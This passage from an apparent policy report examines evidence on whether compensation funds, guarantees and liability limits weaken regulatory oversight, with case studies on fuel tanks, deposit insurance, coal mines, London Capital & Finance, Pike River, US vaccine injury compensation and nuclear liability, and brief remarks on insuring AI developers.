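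The debates before the law passed suggest that enforcement was already weak before private suits were allowed. Senator Philip Hart of Michigan complained that federal authorities had long had strong legal remedies against the pollution of Lake Superior but had failed to use them. He wanted to give the public similar powers. Opponents replied that private suits would disrupt a system that needed technical experts. According to Gardner, the two sides were arguing about whether to allow private suits alongside agency enforcement, not about which of the two to have.

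Other legislatures may choose differently, and their reasons are not well understood. Zambrano and colleagues, whose study also appears in The Regulatory Review's survey, identified more than 3,500 provisions in state laws that allow private enforcement. They tested Farhang's theory, developed for Congress, that legislators turn to lawsuits when they distrust the executive. They found no significant link between private enforcement provisions and political divisions between governors and legislatures. Their count covers only laws that states passed, so it doesn't show whether a state that allowed lawsuits had dropped a plan for inspections or had never considered one.

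## Studies of firms covered by compensation funds and guarantees

Researchers who study compensation funds have mostly measured what the covered firms do, such as how often their fuel tanks leak or how risky their investments are. Their findings mainly help show whether compensation schemes make firms less careful, which affects how much oversight the public needs. A few of these studies also contain some evidence about officials, but less of it.

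### Leaking fuel tanks

The best comparison comes from American filling stations. Underground steel tanks corrode, and leaked fuel can contaminate drinking water. In 1988 the EPA required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, through private insurance or a state fund. Many stations were small businesses that a serious leak could bankrupt. Their owners complained that private insurance was expensive and hard to find, so many states created funds.

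Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared three neighbouring states whose funds began in 1988 or 1989 on nearly identical terms. Tank owners paid a small flat fee, typically $100 per tank each year, regardless of the tank's age. Most of the money came from a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

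Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's basic annual premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for the oldest single-walled tanks. Suppose a station has three single-walled tanks that are 25 years old. Replacing them now instead of a year from now would cut that year's premiums by about $3,300. Doing so would cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest on the earlier spending, so the owner saves money by replacing them now. With a flat fee, early replacement wouldn't reduce premiums, and the owner would do better to wait.

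The table shows how many sites reported a leak each year. It includes sites that had closed and leaves out 1995 because Michigan changed its system halfway through that year.

| State | Clean-up cover from mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | −3.95 |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | −2.42 |
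| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | −1.77 |

Leaks became rarer everywhere as owners replaced old tanks, but Michigan's annual leak rate fell by about 1.5 per 100 sites more than Illinois's did. Michigan had roughly 26,000 sites, so it had about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, the saving was about $400 million.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that operated throughout the period. At those stations, the number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from stations that eventually closed, because Michigan's leak-prone sites shut down sooner. Stations closed at almost the same overall rate in both states, so Michigan did not improve simply by having fewer stations.

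But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. All three states also faced a federal deadline at the end of 1998 for protecting old tanks against corrosion, which would have helped Michigan most. If Michigan's leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites. On that assumption, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200, which is still a large effect. The gap between the two states narrowed in 1996, well before the deadline, which also supports insurance as the cause.

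Owners with private insurance might also have concealed leaks, because reporting one raised their premiums by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because an owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and inspectors or a future buyer would probably find the leak eventually. It is harder to rule out that something else changed in Michigan at the same time, since it was the only one of the three states that switched. The published margins of error account for mistakes in the leak records but not for this possibility. Nine more states later closed their funds to new claims, so other researchers could repeat the test.

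Victims in Michigan kept their protection, since every owner still needed $1 million of cover. The comparison is between two ways of paying for compensation, so it is not evidence that compensation itself makes firms careless.

### Oil companies that had to insure themselves

Texas did the reverse, making oil companies take on a risk they had been able to leave to others. A small company could cause more environmental damage than it could pay for and then go bankrupt. A 2001 law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a company's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record.

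Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement substantially improved small firms' environmental outcomes and reduced their production. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production, which may have done society more harm than good, stopped altogether. The results fit Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms.

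An improvement among small firms could mean that they became more careful or that the worst of them left the industry. The environment benefits either way, but only greater care would show that insurance changes how a firm behaves. Boomhower addresses this partly by checking firms' entry, exit and survival in an online appendix. In a comparison of small and large firms, the effect of a change in oil prices could also be mistaken for the effect of the law, because small firms with expensive wells may react more strongly to the change.

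Insurers in both Michigan and Texas could tell dangerous firms from safe ones. Tank insurers knew that old bare-steel tanks leak, and with several leaks per 100 sites every year, they had plenty of claims to learn from. An insurer of AI developers would have no comparable record of catastrophes to base a discount on.

### Banks and their depositors

Deposit insurance repays customers if their bank fails. It can prevent a run, in which worried depositors all withdraw their money at once and bring down a bank that might have survived. But guidance from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI) warned that protected depositors also stop watching their bank, so insurance could make banks safer or less safe overall.

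Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance, which a government promises in advance, tended to make banking systems less stable. The effect was stronger where institutions were weak, where banks were free to set their own interest rates, where the insurance covered more of people's deposits, and where the government rather than the private sector funded and ran the scheme.

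The main difficulty is that governments often introduce or extend deposit insurance because their banks are already in trouble. Thailand, Malaysia and South Korea promised to cover every deposit during the crises of the late 1990s, as Kane and Demirguc-Kunt (2001) note in *Deposit Insurance Around the Globe*. A researcher who only counted insured countries with troubled banks would blame the insurance for the problems that prompted it. Countries without explicit insurance are also an imperfect comparison, because their depositors may expect a bailout anyway.

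Calomiris and Chen (2018), in *The Spread of Deposit Insurance*, addressed the first difficulty by modelling the international influences on a country's decision to adopt deposit insurance. For example, the European Union made it part of the single banking market in 1994, which gave countries hoping to join a reason to adopt it that did not depend on the health of their own banks. They found that more generous insurance led banks to hold riskier assets. This supports the earlier result but is not conclusive, because a country preparing to join the EU may also open up its financial markets, which could encourage risk-taking even without deposit insurance.

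Research on deregulation is less consistent. Some estimates suggest that deposit insurance makes a banking system safer only once financial markets are free enough, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that insurance does more damage when interest rates are free. The effect also depends on the type of crisis, because insurance is expected to prevent runs but encourage a slow build-up of bad loans. *Banking Instability and Deposit Insurance* therefore separates instability that begins with a run from other kinds.

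Studies within one country can avoid some of these problems but have others. Yin and colleagues describe work by Wheelock and Wilson (1995), which found that banks in a Kansas deposit insurance scheme were more likely to fail than other banks. The insurance may have encouraged its members to take risks, or risky banks may have been the most eager to join. The second explanation doesn't apply to the fuel tanks, because the state funds were so cheap that practically every owner used them.

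### Guarantees for insurance customers

Between 1969 and 1982, American states passed laws creating guaranty funds, which pay a failed insurer's customers and recover the money from the surviving insurers. In *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, Mayers, Lee and Smith compared property and liability insurers before and after these laws passed. The insurers' investments became riskier afterwards, but the increase was statistically significant only for stock insurers, which belong to shareholders.

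A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so it has less to gain from taking risks with their money than an insurer owned by shareholders. Shareholders keep the profit if a risky investment succeeds, and the compensation fund pays customers if it fails badly enough.

The contrast between stock and mutual insurers makes it harder to attribute the change to the economic turmoil of the 1970s, which affected both. But even if the increase is statistically significant in one group and not in the other, the difference between the groups could still be due to chance. Stock insurers, which are owned by shareholders, may also have responded differently to high inflation and interest rates.

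An insurer can also take risks by selling too many policies too cheaply. It receives premiums straight away and pays claims later, so selling policies is a way to borrow. Bohn and Hall (1997), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, found that more than a third of failed property and casualty insurers had increased their premiums by over 50% in the two years before they failed. The growth was stronger in types of insurance where claims take years to arrive, which are the most useful to a company that wants to borrow. The guaranty fund makes this borrowing easier because customers have less reason to ask whether the company will survive. Fast growth could also have caused failures at companies that had misjudged their prices, so the figure alone does not prove that the insurers were exploiting the guarantee.

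The evidence from banks and insurers is less relevant when the victims have no dealings with the firm. Unlike depositors, people living near a leaking tank could never take their business elsewhere, and neither could most victims of a computer worm built with an AI model.

### Workers who could protect themselves

Victims may also be able to prevent the accident. Workers' compensation, which forty-three American states adopted between 1911 and 1921, makes employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, usually through insurance. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) calculates that before the switch, the family of a worker killed in an accident could expect about half a year's earnings on average. Afterward, the payment in most states was worth between two and eight years' earnings. The larger payments gave employers more reason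 to prevent accidents, but gave workers slightly less.

Fishback (1987) and a later version of the same research compared death rates in the leading coal-mining states as they changed their laws on workplace injuries. The later version covers 23 states from 1903 to 1930 and controls for mining regulations, coal prices, machinery and strikes. Workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate, and laws that only made it easier for injured miners to win a lawsuit with a 20% higher rate. Buffum (1992), using a slightly different sample, found increases of 19% and 25% respectively.

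Fishback and Kantor think the explanation lies in how miners worked. Employers paid them by the ton, and a miner could earn more by finishing a load of coal before propping up the roof. Once he could count on compensation for an injury, he had less to lose by taking that risk. He might not expect to die, since only one accident in 50 to 100 was fatal. Employers could have hired enough supervisors to check every corner of the mine, but paying the extra compensation was apparently cheaper.

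The opposite happened in other industries. Chelius (1976) found that workers' compensation reduced deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940. Buffum found that railway accidents fell after a 1906 federal law made railway companies easier to sue. Employers in these industries could prevent accidents more cheaply than mine owners could. A factory foreman could check on sixty men in two hours, while a mine supervisor needed a whole day, and factories could put guards around dangerous blades.

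Evidence from the 1980s suggests a similar effect on fatal accidents. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* estimates that American workplace death rates would have been over 20% higher without workers' compensation, because the premiums gave employers a reason to improve safety. Almost every worker was covered by then, so the estimate uses differences in benefits to predict what would happen with no benefits.

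The older results have weaknesses too. Better reporting may account for part of the increase in coal deaths, though a death is harder to hide than a minor injury. Chelius divided machinery deaths by the size of the whole labour force because he did not know how many hours people spent near machines. When Buffum added more control variables to Chelius's analysis, some versions showed a smaller reduction in deaths that could have been due to chance. The contrast between mines and factories is plausible, but the evidence on factories is weaker.

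The lesson from the mines applies to AI only where victims can help prevent the harm. A business that expects full compensation for a cyberattack may spend less on backups. But the people it serves cannot test a model for dangerous abilities before the developer releases it, so a promise of compensation could not make them less careful about testing.

### Who pays, and whether riskier firms pay more

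The schemes differ in who provides the money and whether a firm can pay less by becoming safer.

| Scheme | Main source of money | Do riskier firms pay more? | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tank funds in Illinois and Indiana | Fuel tax, plus a flat fee | No | Leaks fell less than in Michigan |
| Fuel tank insurance in Michigan | Tank owners | Yes | Leaks fell more than under the funds |
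| Oil company insurance in Texas | Oil companies | Yes | Small firms' environmental outcomes improved |
| Deposit insurance in many countries | Usually banks and governments | Seldom before about 2000 | Banking systems became less stable |
| State guaranty funds for insurers | Surviving insurers | No | Stock insurers' investments became riskier |
| Workers' compensation | Employers | Partly | Deaths rose in coal mines, but fell in some studies of other industries |

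The broad pattern matches the earlier theory of levies, but only the fuel tank study compares flat and risk-based charges for the same activity. Banks, mines and oil wells differ in so many other ways that the remaining rows cannot show how much of the difference comes from pricing.

Kane and Demirguc-Kunt explain that banks typically paid premiums based entirely or largely on the amount of their insured deposits. A bank that switched to riskier loans might therefore pay nothing extra. For insurers' guaranty funds, Bohn and Hall cite Cummins (1988), who showed how premiums based on risk could reduce the incentive to gamble.

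The coal mines are an exception because employers there did pay partly according to risk. State funds and private insurers inspected mines or reviewed their accident records, and charged safer mines less. Mining companies responded with first-aid teams and safety training, but deaths still rose. The premiums gave employers a reason to prevent accidents, but much of the necessary care had to come from miners, who did not pay the premiums. A charge based on risk improves safety only if the firm that pays it can control the danger at a reasonable cost.

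The 1987 version of Fishback's study also separated workers' compensation laws by type of insurer. Death rates were 23% higher where the state fund had a monopoly and 20% higher where it competed with private insurers. Where there was no state fund, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. This might mean that private insurers were better at rewarding safe mines. But the increase was almost as large where private insurers competed with the state fund as where they were excluded, and states that chose to run a fund may have differed from other states in other ways that affected safety.

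### Whether supervisors made up the difference

During the 1990s, Illinois, which kept its fund, and Michigan, which did not, each inspected 30% to 40% of their fuel tanks a year. Illinois had 23 full-time inspectors and Michigan had 21, and more than nine in ten active tanks in both states had the required leak detectors. The fund in Illinois therefore does not seem to have led to fewer inspections than in Michigan, but that level of inspection was not enough for Illinois to match Michigan's improvement. These figures cover the whole decade, so they would not show whether inspections changed when the funds opened or when Michigan's closed.

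Oversight also depends on penalties, and the state funds seem to have weakened the penalty for breaking the rules. Owners were supposed to meet federal technical standards to qualify for payments. William Foskett, an EPA official, told Yin and colleagues in 2004 that he had heard of states that could refuse to pay owners who broke the rules but did not necessarily do so. Owners and state legislators regarded the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have delayed the clean-up. Foskett described assured financing as "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice".

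Foskett's account directly describes how a fund can weaken enforcement. The agency may have wanted owners to obey the rules, but its main sanction would have left polluted soil in the ground. Foskett was passing on anecdotes, so his account cannot show how often this happened. It suggests that, as a precaution, a fund could pay for the clean-up straight away and then recover the money from any owner who had broken the rules, at least if the owner could afford it.

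Private insurers avoided the conflict by acting before a leak. In 1997 one insurer refused to cover a typical system of bare steel tanks from 1975, and two others charged several times as much for it as for a new one. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work for small tank owners when fines and safety mandates do not. Owners can escape a large fine through bankruptcy, and they ignore mandates that agencies do not enforce. But a station could not legally operate without insurance. The government still had to enforce that requirement, though checking that an owner has a policy is much easier than examining every pipe.

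Guaranty funds provide some evidence that better supervision can offset the effects of a guarantee. Bohn and Hall found fewer signs of insurers exploiting the funds where regulators had more resources. But states that spend more on regulators may also have stronger insurance companies, so supervision may not explain the whole difference. A similar finding is that deposit insurance does more damage in countries with weak institutions, but "institutions" covers much more than bank supervision, including honest courts and reliable accounts, which also make it harder for a bank to hide its losses.

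According to Fishback, large coal companies limited the scope of mine safety rules, pressed for rules that fell more on workers than on managers, and weakened enforcement. Their lobbying could explain weak oversight even if compensation had no effect on officials.

### How deposit insurance made delay possible

A guarantee can also let regulators put off closing a failed firm. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has assets worth only $95 million. (These figures are invented.) If regulators close it now, the deposit insurer loses $5 million. If they leave it open, the owners have nothing left to lose, so they make an investment that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $20 million. Success leaves enough to repay everyone. Failure leaves $75 million, and the insurer must find the other $25 million. The insurer's expected loss is now

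50% × $25 million = $12.5 million,

which is two and a half times the cost of closing the bank immediately. An official might still prefer to wait, because half the time there will be no failure to explain. Without insurance, frightened depositors would probably withdraw their money and force the bank to close. With insurance, they can safely leave it there.

American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made mostly home loans, followed much the same course in the 1980s. Regulators allowed many insolvent associations to stay open, and their insured depositors had little reason to withdraw their money. Some of these associations made riskier investments and lost far more. The crisis cost taxpayers over $100 billion.

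Kane and Demirguc-Kunt observe that no large institution failed for about four decades after Congress created deposit insurance in 1933, which encouraged the belief that it could prevent crises at little expense. They point out that taxpayers pay only when supervisors let a bank's losses exceed the money its owners have put in. The size of the savings and loan bill is therefore a sign that supervision failed.

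The guarantee's role in causing that failure is harder to establish. The government's insurance fund did not have enough money to close every insolvent association, and politicians pressed regulators to be lenient. Both would have encouraged delay whatever officials thought about compensation. But neither could have kept the associations open for long if depositors had feared losing their savings. The guarantee allowed the delay to continue, even if it was not why regulators chose to wait.

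Congress responded in 1991 with a law that strengthened oversight. It required regulators to act promptly when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, fell below set standards. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt suggest that a government might get such powers earlier by demanding the right to intervene in failing banks as a condition of insuring them. Banks would have a reason to agree because the insurance helps them attract deposits. The United States had insured deposits for 58 years before it imposed the duty to act promptly, and by then most of the losses had occurred.

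## Case histories of regulators working alongside compensation schemes

After a serious regulatory failure, governments often set up an inquiry that can read internal files and question staff. If officials relaxed oversight because they expected victims to receive compensation, an inquiry might find a memo or a witness to prove that motive, which could not be found by counting inspections.

The five cases below involve a failed British investment firm, a New Zealand coal mine, American vaccines, American nuclear power and a defective car part. The relevant facts in each are what remedy victims had, what advance oversight existed before and after, and whether any document connects the two. The cases were chosen for contrast and include three notorious failures, so they cannot show how often compensation or liability crowds out advance oversight.

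### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds, often paying 8% a year, to ordinary savers and said it lent the money to businesses. When it went into administration in January 2019, over 11,000 people had invested around £237 million, according to HM Treasury.

The FCA had authorised LCF as a firm, but issuing its own bonds was not a regulated activity. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), Britain's levy-funded scheme for customers of failed firms, covers only regulated activities, so most of LCF's investors could not claim compensation from it.

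The Treasury directed the FCA to commission an investigation by a retired judge. The resulting *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (Gloster, 2020) concluded that the FCA had failed to supervise LCF effectively. The FCA had taken over about 50,000 firms from another regulator in 2014 and did not proactively supervise firms like LCF. Its staff wrote to LCF about misleading advertisements six times between January 2016 and August 2017, but never asked whether the breaches were signs of a more serious problem. One person phoned the FCA at least 15 times with detailed concerns.

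Other callers asked whether the FSCS would protect them. Call handlers usually answered correctly, but Gloster identifies eight calls in which they wrongly said or implied that it would. In June 2016, for example, a caller remarked that 8% sounded too good to be true. The call handler found LCF on the FCA's register and said that the FSCS would protect an investment of up to £50,000.

These mistakes may have persuaded some people to invest. They would be evidence of weakened oversight only if supervisors had also believed that investors were protected and had therefore worried less about LCF. Gloster found instead that oversight was weak because staff focused too narrowly on regulated activities, treated each breach as an isolated problem, and lacked the training to spot fraud in a firm's accounts. When a supervisor closed a case about LCF in July 2018, the reason on file was that the concerns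 related to unregulated activities and were "within risk tolerance".

The FCA therefore paid least attention to the part of LCF's business where investors had least protection, the opposite of what we would expect if compensation crowded out oversight. But Gloster did not examine whether the FCA had set the right priorities across all the firms it regulated. If FCA managers had given retail investments a lower priority because the FSCS existed, her investigation could have missed it.

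Most investors eventually received money. The FSCS found that some had valid claims after all, and paid over £58 million to more than 2,800 investors. The government then created a scheme for others, which paid £115 million, according to HM Treasury's *London Capital Finance LCF compensation scheme*. Together these payments equal about 73% of the original investments.

In a statement published by International Adviser, the government warned that the special scheme could create "a moral hazard for investors", who might be less careful if they expected compensation for bad investments. The warning was about savers' choices, not whether supervisors might become less vigilant.

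Oversight became stricter after the collapse. In December 2020, the FCA accepted all nine recommendations that Gloster addressed to it alone, and the government accepted the other four. This was four months before the government gave details of its special compensation scheme, so the payments cannot have prompted the reforms, and the scandal is a more likely cause of both.

### When the regulator cannot be sued

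The £115 million came from taxpayers rather than the FCA's budget. British law protects the FCA and its staff from claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith or breached someone's human rights. LCF's investors therefore could not recover their losses from the FCA by proving negligence.

Immunity of this kind could make crowding out more likely. In the earlier model of an inspection agency, officials do less when they ignore losses that someone else pays for. Making the agency liable would give it a financial reason to count those losses.

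In November 2022, Scottish National Party MPs proposed a clause that would have let consumers sue the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) if it negligently failed to stop prohibited activity that it knew or should have known about, according to Scottish Financial News' *SNP MPs call for end to FCA's legal immunity*. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 16* records a suggestion from the debate that fines could cover the cost, since the FCA had recently fined the bank NatWest £265 million. Parliament did not adopt the clause.

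Scottish Financial News reported that officials thought immunity helped prevent delays to supervisory action. A regulator might hesitate to close a suspicious firm if the firm could sue over a mistake. That is a good reason for immunity from claims by firms, but the clause covered claims by consumers, which would have penalised the FCA for doing too little. Consumer claims could still cause some delay if staff spent more time documenting each decision to protect themselves in court.

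The clause might not have helped LCF's investors either. It applied only to activities within the regulator's legal remit, and LCF could have argued that its bonds were outside that remit. The investors could have replied that the FCA had the power to look at an authorised firm's unregulated business, as Gloster found, but they might still have lost.

The negligent officials would also have paid little of any damages themselves. The FCA is funded by the firms it regulates, so those firms would probably have paid through higher fees. The threat of a lawsuit might still have improved supervision by embarrassing the FCA's leaders or leading firms to complain about the fees.

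### An ombudsman as a second regulator

Others besides the House of Lords committee have complained that Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service acts like a regulator. By law, it must decide each dispute according to what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so a firm can lose even if it followed the FCA's rules. TheCityUK's *Our response to the HM Treasury review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2025), a submission from a group representing financial firms, supported reforms to stop the ombudsman acting as a "quasi-regulator". In *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution*, HM Treasury agreed that the ombudsman had acted as one in a small but significant minority of cases.

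The number of complaints helps explain the firms' concern. City AM's *Government overhauls FOS to curb 'quasi-regulator' role* reports 305,726 complaints in the year to March 2025, and a fee of £650 for each complaint against a firm after the first three in a year. A bank that faced 10,000 complaints about one product would owe about £6.5 million in fees, before any awards, and so would have good reason to change the product even if no FCA rule required it.

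An ombudsman with this much influence adds to oversight, but the FCA might become less willing to write clear rules if it could leave hard questions to the ombudsman. The government's consultation produced no evidence that this had happened. It found instead that the two bodies sometimes applied different standards to the same conduct.

HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) sets out the government's response to comments from 601 people and organisations. The ombudsman will treat a firm that has met the relevant FCA rules as having acted fairly and reasonably on that part of the complaint. It will have to consult the FCA where it considers a rule ambiguous, and report any issue that may affect many consumers or firms. Consumers will normally have ten years to bring a complaint. The government rejected making the ombudsman a subsidiary of the FCA.

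These reforms would make the ombudsman's decisions depend more on the quality of the FCA's rules. A firm that obeyed an overly lax rule would face neither FCA enforcement nor an adverse decision by the ombudsman. At present, the ombudsman can sometimes make up for a poor rule.

However, the duty to report wider problems could strengthen oversight. If the ombudsman notices a pattern across thousands of disputes, it must tell the FCA, which must then assess it. The LCF case shows why the duty to assess matters, since the FCA already had many of the warnings it needed and did not act on them.

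Consumer groups are concerned that the changes could mean cases begin with a presumption in the firm's favour, according to LBC's *'Essential lifeline' for consumers must not be restricted, say organisations*. The Treasury denies that it is weakening the service. Some lawyers for firms are also dissatisfied, because the FCA could still decide years later what a rule had been intended to mean, according to Mondaq's *Modernising The Redress System* (2026). The bill containing the changes passed from the House of Lords to the House of Commons in September 2026 (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

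### Pike River and New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand offers a stronger test of whether guaranteed compensation makes a government neglect prevention, because a public scheme has replaced most injury lawsuits there since 1974. The Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment and part of an injured person's lost earnings, regardless of who was at fault. Employers, workers, motorists and taxpayers finance it. A victim can still sue for exemplary damages, which punish outrageous behaviour, but not for ordinary compensation.

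On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine and 29 men died. Reports from the previous 48 days had recorded explosive levels of methane 21 times. New Zealand had only two mining inspectors at the time.

A government-appointed Royal Commission found in 2012 that the Department of Labour lacked the focus, capacity and strategies to make sure the company obeyed the law, according to Mining Monthly's *Pike commission findings released minister quits*. The department had assumed the company was complying despite ample evidence that it was not, and should have stopped the mine from operating. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* reports that the Commission also blamed the company for rushing to produce coal before the mine was ready, and its directors for paying too little attention to safety.

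The *Commission's Report* of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy has separate chapters on the decline of the mining inspectorate and on how the responsible department managed it. They cover changes in the law, poor support for inspectors and a lack of resources. The Commission did not blame the accident compensation scheme, and none of its 16 recommendations was to bring back injury lawsuits.

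The timing also counts against the scheme as the main cause. In 1979, five years after the scheme began, Parliament passed a new Coal Mines Act, and specialist inspectors still worked under it. In Scoop's *Acting Minister welcomes release of Pike River report* (2012), the acting minister of labour accepted that support for the inspectorate had declined over the previous 20 years. On that account, the decline came in the 1990s and 2000s, after New Zealand had replaced many detailed safety rules with general duties on employers.

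The compensation scheme may still have weakened oversight more gradually. Without injury lawsuits, fewer lawyers and expert witnesses looked for dangerous practices and fewer expensive judgments embarrassed ministers, so the government might have found it easier to neglect inspectors. But the same government was reducing detailed regulation in other areas, so it would have trusted employers too much even without the scheme.

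Workers' compensation also prevents most injured American coal miners from suing their employers, but federal law requires a complete inspection of every underground mine at least four times a year. A no-fault scheme therefore need not lead to a tiny inspectorate. Frequent inspections do not always prevent disasters, however, since an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia also killed 29 men in 2010.

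Lawsuits would have been a weak threat to Pike River's owner in any case, because it could not have paid large damages, which is the judgment-proof problem in Shavell's theory. The company went into receivership within a month of the first explosion. A court later ordered it to pay NZ$3.41 million, or NZ$110,000 for each dead man and each of the two survivors, and it could not pay even that.

New Zealand kept its accident compensation scheme when it created a workplace safety regulator in 2013, in line with the first recommendation in a list that NZHistory published, and when it later passed a stricter safety law. The scheme therefore did not prevent stronger oversight once a disaster created enough political pressure, though it may have done nothing to create that pressure earlier.

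### American childhood vaccines

In 1986, Congress protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits. Parents had been suing over injuries they attributed to the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Some manufacturers left the market and others raised prices, which threatened the supply of childhood vaccines (KFF, *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*, 2026).

People who believe that a covered vaccine injured them must first apply to a federal compensation programme. They do not have to prove negligence, and if their injury and its timing match an official table, the programme usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. They can reject an award and sue the manufacturer, but the law restricts what they can claim. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot argue that a vaccine's design was defective.

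A tax on each dose finances the programme. Manufacturers pay the same rate for a riskier vaccine as for a safer one against the same disease, so the tax doesn't reward safety improvements. According to the earlier theory of flat levies, regulation should become stricter when such a fund replaces liability.

The 1986 law that created the compensation programme also added to oversight. It required doctors and manufacturers to report certain injuries after vaccination, and required the health secretary to promote safer vaccines. Manufacturers still needed a licence from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which required evidence from clinical trials. Expanding compensation and oversight in the same statute is an example of crowding in, but it does not show that the compensation programme caused legislators to want more monitoring. Public alarm about vaccines could explain both.

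In 1999, the reporting system revealed a vaccine's danger without the need for a lawsuit. The FDA had licensed the vaccine in August 1998 to protect against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Within a year, officials received 15 reports of babies developing a blocked bowel after vaccination and recommended suspending the vaccine's use. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

Compensation claims have been a less reliable signal. KFF attributes one surge in claims to public concern that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, a link that researchers later found to be false. The programme dismissed those claims for lack of credible evidence. An agency that chose what to investigate only by counting claims could have spent years on that false link.

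One preventive duty lapsed in 1998, when the government disbanded the task force on safer childhood vaccines that the 1986 law had created. The government revived it in August 2025. The lapse would fit crowding out if officials had lost interest because injured children could receive compensation, but no official appears to have given that reason. The FDA continued to require licences, and other agencies expanded their monitoring of vaccine injuries.

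By September 2025, the programme had received 28,673 petitions and found 12,019 of them compensable, according to KFF. Its fund held $4.66 billion. From 2006 to 2024, it found fewer than two petitions compensable for every million doses distributed. Serious injuries therefore appear to be rare, but some injured people never apply, and the programme also compensates people whose injuries may have had another cause.

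*The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that petitioners bring their claims against the health secretary. The secretary also oversees the agencies that license and recommend vaccines, so admitting that a vaccine is dangerous could lead to more claims against the government. Those claims do not reduce the agencies' own budgets, because the vaccine tax funds the compensation.

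Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025, wants to change the programme. He proposed a longer deadline for claims, according to Claims Journal's *RFK Jr. Vows Overhaul of Lawsuit-Sparing Vaccine Injury Program* (2025). Vaccine expert Paul Offit feared that Kennedy would make it easier to bring unfounded lawsuits and so drive companies out of business. Many of the possible changes would need Congress to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves*.

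Kennedy can influence the programme by changing which vaccines are recommended, because it covers vaccines recommended for routine use in children or pregnant women. In January 2026, the government stopped recommending that all children receive six vaccines, including those against flu and hepatitis B, according to Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* (2026). A court suspended the new schedule on 16 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026). Here, the change in officials' vaccine advice may change the remedy, so the influence would run from oversight to compensation.

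Other proposals would enlarge the programme. A petition asks Kennedy to add hundreds of injuries to the table. Legal scholars oppose this for lack of evidence, according to George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026). At $500,000 each, the programme's fund could pay only about 9,300 more claims. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would admit claims over COVID-19 vaccines. Those claims now go to a separate programme. According to KFF, it had found only 95 of 10,981 eligible by March 2026, with about 4,000 still undecided.

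### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also protected an industry that might not otherwise have existed. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, while a government study that year estimated that a severe accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress required operators to buy the available insurance, promised another $500 million of public money, and limited total liability to $560 million.

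Operators have since replaced the public money with an industry pool. Each large reactor must now have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus 5% for legal costs. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total is

$0.5 billion + (95 × $158 million × 1.05) = about $16.3 billion.

Operators pay into this second layer only after an accident. Each then owes at most about $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years. Congress has promised to consider further help if the damage exceeds the limit. In 2024 it extended the system until the end of 2065.

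Losses from a severe accident could exceed the limit. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since the 2011 disaster, several times the American limit. Like a judgment-proof firm, an American operator has no financial reason to prevent losses above the limit.

The pool also charges every reactor the same amount regardless of how safe the reactor is, so it has the same weakness as the flat levies in the earlier example.

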